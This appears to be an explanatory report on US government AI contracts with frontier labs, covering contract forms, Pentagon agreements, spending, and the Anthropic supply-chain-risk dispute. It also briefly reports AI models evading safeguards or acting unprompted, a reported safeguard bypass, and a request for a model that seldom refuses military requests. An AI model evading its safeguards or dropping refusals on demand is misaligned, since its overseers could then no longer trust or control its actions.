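# Government contracts with private AI companies and their effect on the pace of AI progress

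## What governments can direct through a contract, and what pace means

Under a government AI contract, a state pays a private company to develop, adapt or supply AI systems. These contracts matter because the most capable general-purpose models come mostly from a few private companies, called frontier labs, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In 2025 the US Department of Defense (also known as the Pentagon and, since September of that year, as the Department of War) signed agreements with all four. Whether such deals speed AI progress up, slow it down, or mostly change what companies build and who can use it is unclear. The answer depends a good deal on how one defines a contract and progress.

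### From grant to ownership

In a contract, a government describes something it wants and a company agrees to supply it for a price. Either side can refuse to sign. Governments also have stronger tools and weaker ones, such as grants, which put money toward a purpose and let the recipient decide most of the rest. In the 1990s, for example, the US National Science Foundation funded research on digital libraries at Stanford University. The search method behind Google came out of that work, although the foundation had not asked for a search engine.

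Under a contract, the government specifies what it is paying for. The US Army wanted a headset that would help soldiers read their surroundings and find targets, and Microsoft modified a commercial augmented-reality product to make one. According to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Army signed a ten-year agreement with a ceiling of $21.9 billion, then cut the programme back after the headset ran into hardware and software problems. A ceiling is the most the government can spend under a contract, and it is a poor guide to what companies receive. In fiscal years 2021 to 2024, the whole Defense Department legally committed (obligated) $1.7 billion to Microsoft through agreements of this type.

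A regulation binds every company that fits its description without needing the company's agreement, even if the company sells nothing to the government. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of powerful AI models to give the government their safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the order as an early move toward state control. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

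An equity stake makes the state a part-owner, as when the US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Full ownership is the last step. In 2021, Britain's Ministry of Defence bought Sheffield Forgemasters, a steelmaker that already supplied it with parts for the navy's nuclear submarines.

This order is only rough. The Intel stake came without a board seat, and the government agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters, so the stake probably gives it less day-to-day influence than a reporting rule or being a very large customer would. A contract lets a government set the product, the delivery date, the security requirements and the computer systems on which a model must run, and bargain over permitted uses. It gives the government no say over what the company trains next, who else it sells to or when it releases a model to the public, unless the company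 agrees to that in the contract too.

### The Defense Production Act

The US Defense Production Act blurs the line between a contract and an order. Congress passed it in September 1950 to meet the industrial demands of the Korean War, and later presidents have used it for purposes as different as missiles and baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. The original Act also let the president requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labour disputes and control consumer and property loans. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that Congress let those four powers lapse in 1953. The current Act therefore does not let the government seize an AI company.

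Three parts of the Defense Production Act (DPA) remain, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes them. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other customers' orders. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration used it to prioritise vaccine-related work during the COVID-19 pandemic. The statute ties this power to findings about scarcity and the needs of national defence. Title III provides funding through loans, loan guarantees, subsidies, purchases and promises to purchase. Title VII contains definitions and some further powers, including one to arrange voluntary agreements with industry.

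Title I could plausibly give the government priority for chips or computing time. It is much less clear whether the law could make a lab change how it trains a model, or what the model will refuse to do, since Congress wrote it with factories in mind. The Act nevertheless played a part in the Department of Defense's February 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic (Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, 2026).

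The US government has so far used Title III to steer industry more than its wartime origin suggests. In 2025 Congress set aside $1 billion under the Act without further direction in the statute. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the administration then allocated up to $425 million to upgrades at 13 coal-fired power plants, up to $75 million to a coal export terminal and $42 million to a gas pipeline to New York. Grabow (2026) objects in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have stretched "national defense" until the law can subsidise almost any favoured industry. That breadth means a president who wanted to pay for AI data centres or chips this way might need little new law. The sums could also grow. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, most of it for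 the pandemic, and the Department of Defense asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027 alone.

Most of these powers expire on 11 December 2026. A stopgap spending law moved the date from 30 September (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed that law on 2 September, according to *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026). A bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 would renew the Act for five years, but would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Under that bill, a president could not use Title I for an AI order just by judging that the order was good for defence.

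### Soft nationalization

Some writers on AI governance use the term "soft nationalization" for government control that builds up through many partial measures, without the government buying the company. These measures include reporting duties, security rules, limits on customers, government advisers inside the company, and contracts. The writers expect this because an outright takeover looks so hard. Several of the companies involved are worth more than a trillion dollars, their AI labs are closely tied to the rest of their business, and many American officials credit private competition for the country's lead.

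The Cairo Review describes three stages of increasing state control. In the first, the state gains visibility through model evaluations, incident reports and disclosure of computing clusters. The second is conditional permission, where officials have a say over some releases and over who may use a model. The third is operational integration, which includes classified development work, government-directed use of computing capacity, and military and intelligence agencies that depend on buying from the labs. Seizure becomes a serious option only if all this fails or a crisis hits. A single purchase is a mild tool, but heavy dependence on purchased models comes late in the sequence, because an army that relies on a model will want guaranteed access to it and the power to override its maker.

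For China, the same essay uses the term "state steering". Beijing can already shape companies through procurement, model registration, allocation of computing power and informal guidance, so it has less need to take them over. It also has a reason not to, because a nationalized lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with priority access to state computing power.

The idea is hard to test as a forecast, since nearly anything a government does to a lab can count as one more step. American events in 2026 fit it unevenly. A presidential order in June rejected licensing for new models and offered labs a voluntary way to give the government early access. Around the same time, the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, because of a reported way around its safeguards. Neither action involved ownership, and both fall well short of a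 national project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes such a project as the US government itself racing to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide.

### Four forms of contract

The form of a contract determines who carries the risk. Suppose a government hires a company to build a system that translates intercepted messages in a rare language. The company expects the work to cost $100 million, but it ends up costing $150 million.

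Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays the company's allowed costs and adds a fee. If those costs are $150 million and the fee is $8 million, the government pays $158 million. It can usually stop paying at an agreed limit, but then it has an unfinished system. Under a fixed-price contract for $108 million, the company would lose $42 million on the same work. Fixed-price contracts often split the price into instalments, each due when the company meets a milestone, so if the project fails halfway, the government pays only the instalments already earned. Under an advance purchase commitment, the government promises to buy the finished system for $108 million if it passes agreed tests, and pays nothing until then. If the system never works, the company loses the entire $150 million it spent. Each form gives companies different reasons to economise or take risks.

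The fourth form, the other transaction agreement, is a US contract outside most of the standard procurement rules. The name refers to which rules apply, not how the government pays. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Department of Defense, for example, was an other transaction agreement for a fixed amount. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* explains that these agreements are legally binding, but officials can change or leave out clauses on audits, payment, termination and intellectual property that an ordinary contract must contain.

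| Form | Who sets the goal | Who bears overruns | Who owns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus | Government, which can revise it as work goes on | Government, up to any agreed limit | Company usually keeps patents; government gets broad rights to use what it paid to develop |
| Fixed-price with milestones | Both sides, in advance | Company | Depends on the terms; an existing commercial product stays the company's, under licence |
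| Advance purchase commitment | Government sets the test; company picks the method | Company, which also bears outright failure | Company keeps the technology; government gets the units it buys |
| Other transaction agreement | Negotiated, often jointly | Negotiated | Negotiated |

Private money has paid for nearly all frontier model training, so an agency that signs a contract normally gets access to a model, and perhaps a customised version of it, but does not own the model and cannot keep, copy or retrain it as it likes.

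The Defense Acquisition University's *Prototype Other Transactions* lists four conditions, and the Department of Defense may use an other transaction agreement for a prototype only if the deal meets at least one of them: a nonprofit research institute or a company that does little traditional defence work takes a significant part; every significant participant is a small business or a company that does little traditional defence work; at least a third of the money comes from outside the federal government; or a senior official finds that the circumstances justify the agreement. If the prototype succeeds, the department can give the same company the production order without a new competition, provided that it chose the company competitively and the original agreement allowed for this, so a small early award can decide who gets a much larger one later.

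The flexibility may help the department attract new suppliers. GAO had earlier found that some companies that do not typically work with the government were deterred by concerns about intellectual property rights, the time the department can take to award a contract and the need to set up a special accounting system. The department's obligations through these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. However, the agreements provide weaker oversight. Of 18 weapon programmes that GAO examined, ten planned to return to standard contracts for production, which officials said help them see the company's costs and avoid overpaying.

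### Frontier pace, adoption pace and direction

"AI progress" covers at least three things that a contract might affect. Frontier pace is how fast the world's best models improve. Adoption pace is how fast a particular user, such as an army or a tax office, puts available models to use. Direction is which capabilities and uses companies develop, whatever the speed.

Researchers use several imperfect measures of the pace of frontier AI progress. A capability index combines a model's scores on many tests into one number, which lets researchers track the best score over time even as individual tests become too easy. A task time horizon is the time a skilled person would need to complete tasks that a model completes successfully 50% of the time. It is easier to interpret than an index score, but it depends heavily on which tasks the testers choose, and they have mostly chosen software tasks.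 Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It measures an input to progress, and better methods can produce more capability from the same number of operations.

The pace of adoption can be measured by how many people in an organisation use a model each week, how many requests they send, and how long after the model's public release they got access to it. Licence counts can overstate adoption, since a ministry may buy 50,000 licences that few employees use. Direction has no standard measure, but one can look at the share of a company's staff, money or computing that goes to, for instance, military planning, or check whether its models improve faster at cyberattack than at medicine.

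A contract can change one of these without changing the others. By early 2026, according to The Cairo Review, Anthropic had integrated its Claude models into classified government systems. A contract that does only that could let thousands of analysts on a classified network use a model they couldn't use before, which would raise adoption pace in that agency. It wouldn't change the best score on any capability index or the training compute behind that score, because the company had already trained the model. If the company installs the model unaltered, direction doesn't change either. The contract might later raise frontier pace by bringing in revenue for the next training run, or lower it by pulling good engineers away from that run, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

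### The comparison with no contract

The effect of a contract is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the second outcome, and the obvious substitutes for it, such as the lab's spending before the contract, are misleading. Suppose a lab spends $5 billion on training one year, signs a $200 million government contract, and spends $7 billion the next year. Investors might have financed the whole increase anyway, in which case the contract did not speed up frontier progress. The contract might have reassured those investors and led them to provide money they would otherwise have withheld. Or it might have tied up staff and computing the lab wanted for its next model, so that the $7 billion produced less progress than it would have without the contract.

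Comparing labs that hold government contracts with labs that don't is also an unreliable way to measure the contracts' effect on pace. Governments tend to pick companies that are already ahead, which would probably have improved faster anyway. Even a contract that clearly changed one lab may have had little effect on overall AI progress if a competitor would have built the same thing a few months later.

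A contract's effect on pace also depends on what the government would have done without it. The government might have stayed out, issued a compulsory order, regulated the lab, taken an equity stake, or tried to build the system itself. A contract that slows a lab slightly, compared with leaving it alone, could still be the fastest way for the government to get what it wants. Claims about contracts and pace often don't specify the alternative, so two people who agree on every fact can reach opposite conclusions because one is comparing the contract with the private market and the other with a government takeover.

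Data on the outcomes of US defence prototype agreements are incomplete. The Department of Defense obligated over $16 billion through these agreements in fiscal year 2024, but GAO found that the department does not systematically track which of them led to standard production contracts. The department therefore cannot assess how far the agreements deliver equipment that soldiers can use.

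## The contracts now in force and how large they are

The best-documented contracts between the US government and frontier labs are four agreements from mid-2025. The Department of Defense signed the first with OpenAI in June and the others, with Anthropic, Google and xAI, in July. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced them as a group, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). Their stated purpose was to speed up the department's adoption of advanced AI, rather than the development of frontier models, partly through "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a task over several steps with little supervision. The office called its approach "commercial-first", meaning that it would adapt the companies' existing technology to military problems.

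### Money committed under the four agreements

The department committed far less than $200 million to each company. The Pentagon's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists $1,999,998 obligated at signing to each of Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco firm. AIQ Phase is almost certainly xAI's contracting entity, since xAI is the only announced July winner otherwise missing from the list. Breaking Defense (2025) reported just under $2 million for OpenAI. The four obligations total about $8 million, or 1% of the combined ceiling.

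Later records show almost no increase in value. By 31 March 2026, according to HigherGov, a database of US government contracts, the end date of OpenAI's award had been extended by a year, to June 2027, and its potential value had grown by one dollar, to $1,999,999. The award notices listed an expected completion date of July 2026, but Anthropic described its agreement as a two-year one from the start, so all four contracts probably run officially until mid-2027.

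OpenAI and the department amended their agreement in February 2026, yet a month later the public total was still $2.0 million. Perhaps the department pays for the newer work through another contract, or the record lags behind. This is hard to check because, as Poulson notes in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, other transaction agreements don't appear on USAspending.gov, the government's main public spending site. Poulson also found a smaller agreement that had attracted little attention, and there may well be others. Under this one, OpenAI provides "AI platform training" to the military's cyberwarfare command. HigherGov shows $3.5 million for it, fully obligated, which is 75% more than the department had visibly committed under the much better-known $200 million contract.

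### What the contract documents require

Many of the terms became public only in September 2026, after The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of paperwork, many of them heavily redacted. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

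All four agreements contain a two-way information-sharing clause. The department can give a lab datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The lab gives the department access to its best language models, briefings on how they perform, and projections of how the technology will develop. The lab also comments on the department's strategy for adopting frontier AI, which means it advises a customer on how to use its products and presumably on how much to buy.

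The test datasets probably have the most influence on the direction of AI progress. Engineers find it much easier to improve what they can measure, and a lab that can score its models on intelligence analysis has the means and a reason to make them better at it. Government data might also help a firm improve its commercial products.

The agreements also call for "risk forecasting" and "threat ideation exercises", in which lab staff try to predict the dangers of future models so that the department can avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the labs' forecasts so far offer little evidence and focus on risks that suit the labs, such as an AI arms race. She would prefer independent assessors. The labs do have a conflict of interest, but they also know things about their unreleased models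 that an outside assessor might not be able to find out.

The department hoped that this exchange would allow "iterative refinement" of the labs' models for practical problems, including cybersecurity and autonomous systems. At $2 million per company, this seems more likely to mean that a lab would adapt a finished model for military users, for instance by training it a little further on military examples. That would slightly shift the direction of AI development without improving the best general-purpose models. The phrase could also mean that military feedback would change how a lab trains its main models, which could affect the pace of frontier progress. Later versions of the contracts add more deliverables, but the government redacted the descriptions, so this second reading remains possible.

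An amendment to OpenAI's agreement dated 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside the military, helping government staff install and use OpenAI's system. They can go to combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or field, and to other "warfighting support settings". Supplying these engineers could strain OpenAI more than any other part of the deal, because even a lab that can raise billions from investors has a limited number of people who know its models well, and they can't work on the next model while they are installing software on a base. How much this matters depends on how many go and whether they would otherwise have done research. Many would probably have been helping other large customers.

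The same documents include a request for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would seldom decline a military request. OpenAI and the department both say this was draft text that isn't in the final contract. OpenAI says it rejected the wording and the department agreed to remove it. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, gives some reasons to doubt this: The Intercept had asked only for final documents, none of the released pages were marked as drafts, and a government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Even if the text was only a draft, it shows that the department wanted an existing model to behave differently.

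### Classified networks

OpenAI announced in late February 2026 that it would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reported that the agreement reflected the company's principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. The agreement did not reassure critics, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides agreed within days to adjust the surveillance terms.

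By 1 May the department had agreements of this kind with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) describes the networks as Impact Levels 6 and 7, the department's security grades for classified data, the higher of which covers top-secret material. Anthropic's models were the first to reach classified systems, but the company is not on the list because of a dispute over permitted uses.

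Of the eight companies, eWeek's *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* lists OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Nvidia as sources of models, and Amazon and Microsoft as sources of computing infrastructure. Reflection had not yet released a model to the public, so the department may be getting early versions of one. That would be a small exception, since the government usually gets a model after everyone else.

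The department describes its permitted use of these systems as "lawful operational use". Google's contract also provides for changes to its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*, and the deals with other companies contain similar language. Such a clause gives the government some influence over the direction of AI, limited to how a trained model behaves for one customer.

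DefenseScoop gives no price for any of the eight deals, but it quotes the department as saying that the companies "will provide resources" to get their systems running on both kinds of network. At first, then, computing and staff time may flow mainly from the companies to the government. In return, a lab gets a position that rivals can't easily copy, because an American company needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it for a facility security clearance. A lab with cleared staff and an approved installation is much better placed to win the next classified contract.

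### GenAI.mil, discount licences and the Genesis Mission

Most of the department's staff are more likely to use these models on GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work that the department launched in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It first offered Google's Gemini. The department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. The department expects people to use its version of ChatGPT for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

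Elsewhere in government, the labs have sold their products for almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches for $1 (GSA 2025). The next month GSA obtained Grok for 42 cents per agency. At these prices the labs are subsidising the government, presumably hoping agencies will keep buying a tool their staff have got used to. The most recent deal, which GSA announced in September 2026, is closer to normal pricing. Agencies will get ChatGPT at a discount for more than two years, but will pay according to how much they use.

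In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced collaboration agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, as part of its Genesis Mission. President Trump launched the mission by executive order in November 2025 to bring AI together with the supercomputers, datasets and scientists of the national laboratories. The agreements are more about working together than ordering a product, so they have no ceiling to compare with those on the Department of Defense's contracts.

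These contracts could still matter more for AI progress than their cost suggests, because good scientific data and experts who can check a model's answers are scarce and hard to get with money alone. The visible results so far are in the speed of science. OpenAI reports that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used ChatGPT to develop a preliminary fusion-research model in hours, when the work could have taken months. This is a single case reported by the vendor, and it doesn't show that the laboratory's work improved ChatGPT.

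| Arrangement | What the companies get | What they supply |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype agreements | About $2 million each on the public record, test data, briefings on missions and plans | Model access, prototypes, risk forecasts, exercises; engineers on site in OpenAI's case |
| Classified-network agreements | Payments of unpublished size, and a route to classified customers | Models or cloud computing, and resources to install them |
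| GenAI.mil | Access to a workforce of more than 3 million | Approved versions of commercial models |
| GSA licences | Token sums at first, fees by use later | Chatbots for government agencies |
| Genesis Mission | Contact with national laboratories' scientists, data and supercomputers | Models, tools and technical help |

### Federal AI spending as a whole

*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) gives a wider total. It counts 1,743 new federal contracts that have "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the description and effective dates from September 2023 to March 2026. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under these contracts, about 8% of their combined ceiling of $91.8 billion. The obligations average roughly $2.8 billion a year over the period.

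Part of the gap arises because most of the potential value is in contracts that price each order separately, so an agency can sign one with a huge ceiling and then order very little. Denford and colleagues take this as a sign that agencies are still experimenting. They also see the market maturing, since more contracts now have fixed prices and large established vendors have entered it.

The Department of Defense accounts for almost all of the potential value, at $90.7 billion. The Department of Health and Human Services is next among the agencies discussed, with $138 million.

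Spending clearly grew a great deal, but the exact multiple isn't reliable. Denford and colleagues say the potential value of the Defense Department's contracts rose 1,605%, from $4.3 billion in their 2024 analysis to $90.7 billion, but those two figures work out to a rise of about 2,009%. They also count 657 Defense Department contracts in 2024, although their entire 2024 dataset has 489. The larger number may be a running total that includes earlier years, in which case some of the comparisons are between a cumulative figure and one for new contracts only. Searching by keyword adds error in both directions, because it counts the full value of large contracts that mention AI only in passing and misses AI work described in other terms.

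Little of this money visibly reaches frontier labs. The $8 million obligated at signing under the four prototype agreements is about a tenth of 1% of the $7.2 billion. The labs' true share is higher because they also sell through contractors. For instance, Anthropic's models reached classified systems through the data-analysis company Palantir.

### The contracts beside private money

If the department spent up to the $200 million ceiling on all four contracts over two years, it would spend $400 million a year. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the capital spending that the largest technology companies plan for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The total is as much as $740 billion, consistent with the figure of more than $720 billion in *AI spending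 surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). The contracts would equal about 0.05% of the four companies' planned spending.

| Government money | Per year | Share of $740 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Obligated at signing under the four prototype agreements | $4 million | 0.0005% |
| The four ceilings, spent in full | $400 million | 0.05% |
| Obligated under all federal AI contracts in the Denford count | $2.8 billion | 0.4% |

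OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the four big spenders, so it is fairer to compare their contracts with their own revenue. OpenAI's revenue was running at $10 billion a year when it won its contract, according to BusinessWorld's *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract*. Half of the ceiling, $100 million, would have added 1% to that, and the $2 million actually obligated was 0.02% of it. BusinessWorld also reported that OpenAI said in March 2025 it would raise up to $40 billion from investors, 200 times the ceiling of its prototype agreement. Anthropic's projected yearly revenue more than doubled, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in March 2026, according to Financial Times figures that Poulson quotes. The company fell out with the Department of Defense during the same months.

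These ratios are imperfect because capital spending pays for buildings and chips that do many jobs besides training frontier models, and only Alphabet among the four big spenders holds one of the 2025 agreements. The contracts would look somewhat larger next to the labs' spending on training alone, which the labs don't publish. The ratios also miss some government spending, since classified deals have no public price and sales through contractors and to intelligence agencies are mostly undisclosed. If agencies eventually spent the whole $91.8 billion in the Denford count, that would equal about 12% of one year of the four companies' capital spending, though the money would be spread over years and go largely to firms that don't train frontier models.

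Whatever its price, a contract can also affect investors' confidence, place demands on a lab's engineers or lead to production orders. Even $2 million may determine what a lab's small government team builds. The size of the contracts therefore doesn't prove that they have no effect on the pace of frontier AI. But it is strong evidence against the idea that the government speeds up frontier AI simply by paying for it, because the sums on record are very small relative to the labs' finances.

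### Use inside the Department of Defense

If the contracts work as intended, the effect should show up in adoption. The department said in May 2026 that over 1.3 million of its people had used GenAI.mil in five months, according to DefenseScoop. That is around 40% of those eligible, which is quick for an organisation of its size. Use per person was less impressive. The department also reported tens of millions of prompts. If that means 20 to 99 million, each user averaged roughly 15 to 75 over the five months, or between one every ten days and three or four a week. Many of the 1.3 million probably tried the portal a few times and stopped, while a smaller group used it heavily.

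Some officials find the government's AI tools much slower to work with than commercial ones. One told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official said this was because GenAI.mil has no connection to an email inbox and no API access, so other software can't call the model directly. Another official was more enthusiastic and had told staff to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in.

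The twelvefold difference is one anonymous official's impression, not a measurement. The official also complained of being unable to build agents, although the department had said in May that its staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of them. They may have meant different things by "agent", since a chatbot with saved instructions is much less useful than a program that can act in other systems. Either way, the complaint is about integration and permissions, which a better model wouldn't fix.

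OpenAI won its prototype agreement in June 2025, but ChatGPT did not reach GenAI.mil until more than 14 months later. The public can usually use a new commercial model on the day it is released. In July 2025 CDAO was already offering commercial models to military headquarters through an Army system and to other staff through existing data platforms, so some of the use on GenAI.mil has presumably replaced use of those older tools.

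Speed is also part of the case for signing several suppliers. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Defense Department adviser, told DefenseScoop that people learn faster when they can compare models, and that much of the department's work is filling in forms and formatting talking points. She also said that real effects at scale would require training staff not to delegate too much to AI. If she is right, the next gains in adoption will depend more on the department than on what the labs supply.

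### A Senate bill on AI contractors

Congress may attach new duties to contracts of this size. In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would give the secretary of defense 180 days to write reporting rules for large AI contractors. A covered company would have to tell the department about its security practices and who has access to its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It would also have to disclose when a model evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt. The company would have to report serious incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours, and material vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days. At least every 90 days it would have to certify that its information was still accurate.

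Similar proposals already existed. In June, Gillibrand had introduced a bill on accountable military use of AI, *To provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The House Rules Committee (2026) posted an amendment that month that would have the department write voluntary guidance for AI contractors on insider threats and espionage.

The October bill would use government purchasing to impose some of the requirements that a regulation could, before any general federal law on AI safety is in place. Reports and certificates take staff time, but they are unlikely to slow research much at a company with billions in revenue. A lab that found the requirements too heavy could decline to sell to the department and, judging by the revenue figures, could probably afford to lose the sales.

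The bill would cover companies with Defense Department AI deals worth $100 million or more, among other conditions. Which companies it covers could depend on whether officials count a contract's ceiling or the money obligated under it. Each of the four 2025 agreements has a ceiling of twice that amount, but the publicly recorded obligations for each are far below it.

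## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was the first frontier lab to get its models onto the Department of Defense's classified networks. In March 2026 it also became the first lab the department excluded, after the two disagreed over whether a company that sells a model to the military may limit its lawful uses. The dispute is the closest thing so far to a test of how AI progress is affected when a leading lab loses its defence business, though an imperfect one.

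### From contract talks to an ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits were only contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while the limits were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

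The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil and the department asked for a right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two exceptions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so the exceptions now conflicted with a department-wide rule.

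Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because it thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. It objected to surveillance partly because, as chief executive Dario Amodei argued, AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would protect Americans less than it seems to. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

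Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which bars a supplier's products from some government systems and from contractors' work on them, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation would treat Claude as too dangerous to use, while using the Act would treat it as essential.

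Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and gave the Department of Defense and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours. It said the deal protected much the same principles on surveillance and the use of force. Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. The department was evidently willing to sign a contract that touched on these subjects, so it may have cared less about them than about who would make the final decisions on them.

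Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The San Francisco court dated this order to 5 March, but the appeals court in Washington dated it to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

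### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws, one of them from 2018. Lawfare explains that challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It filed both on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | That "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously add functions to or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | That "any person" may do similar things, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
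| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, No. 26-1049 |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2-1, 25 September 2026 |

Croxton (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the government typically gives this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments.

The early rulings differed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued an injunction on 26 March that suspended the designation under the 2010 law, Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. She left the department free to stop using Claude by ordinary means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military AI supply during an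 active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This left Anthropic protected from the broadest penalties but still shut out of the department's systems.

In August Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it he said that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

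The government's technical argument also changed during the lawsuit. Michael first said that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. After Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, the government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that the department tests each new model and decides when to install it. She also found that Hegseth had not explained why milder measures wouldn't work, and that the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence rather than from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Anthropic lost on one main point, its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional authority.

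The D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, concluded that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains the reasoning in detail in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. On that reading, a supplier can be a supply chain risk because of what it does to a product, whatever its reasons.

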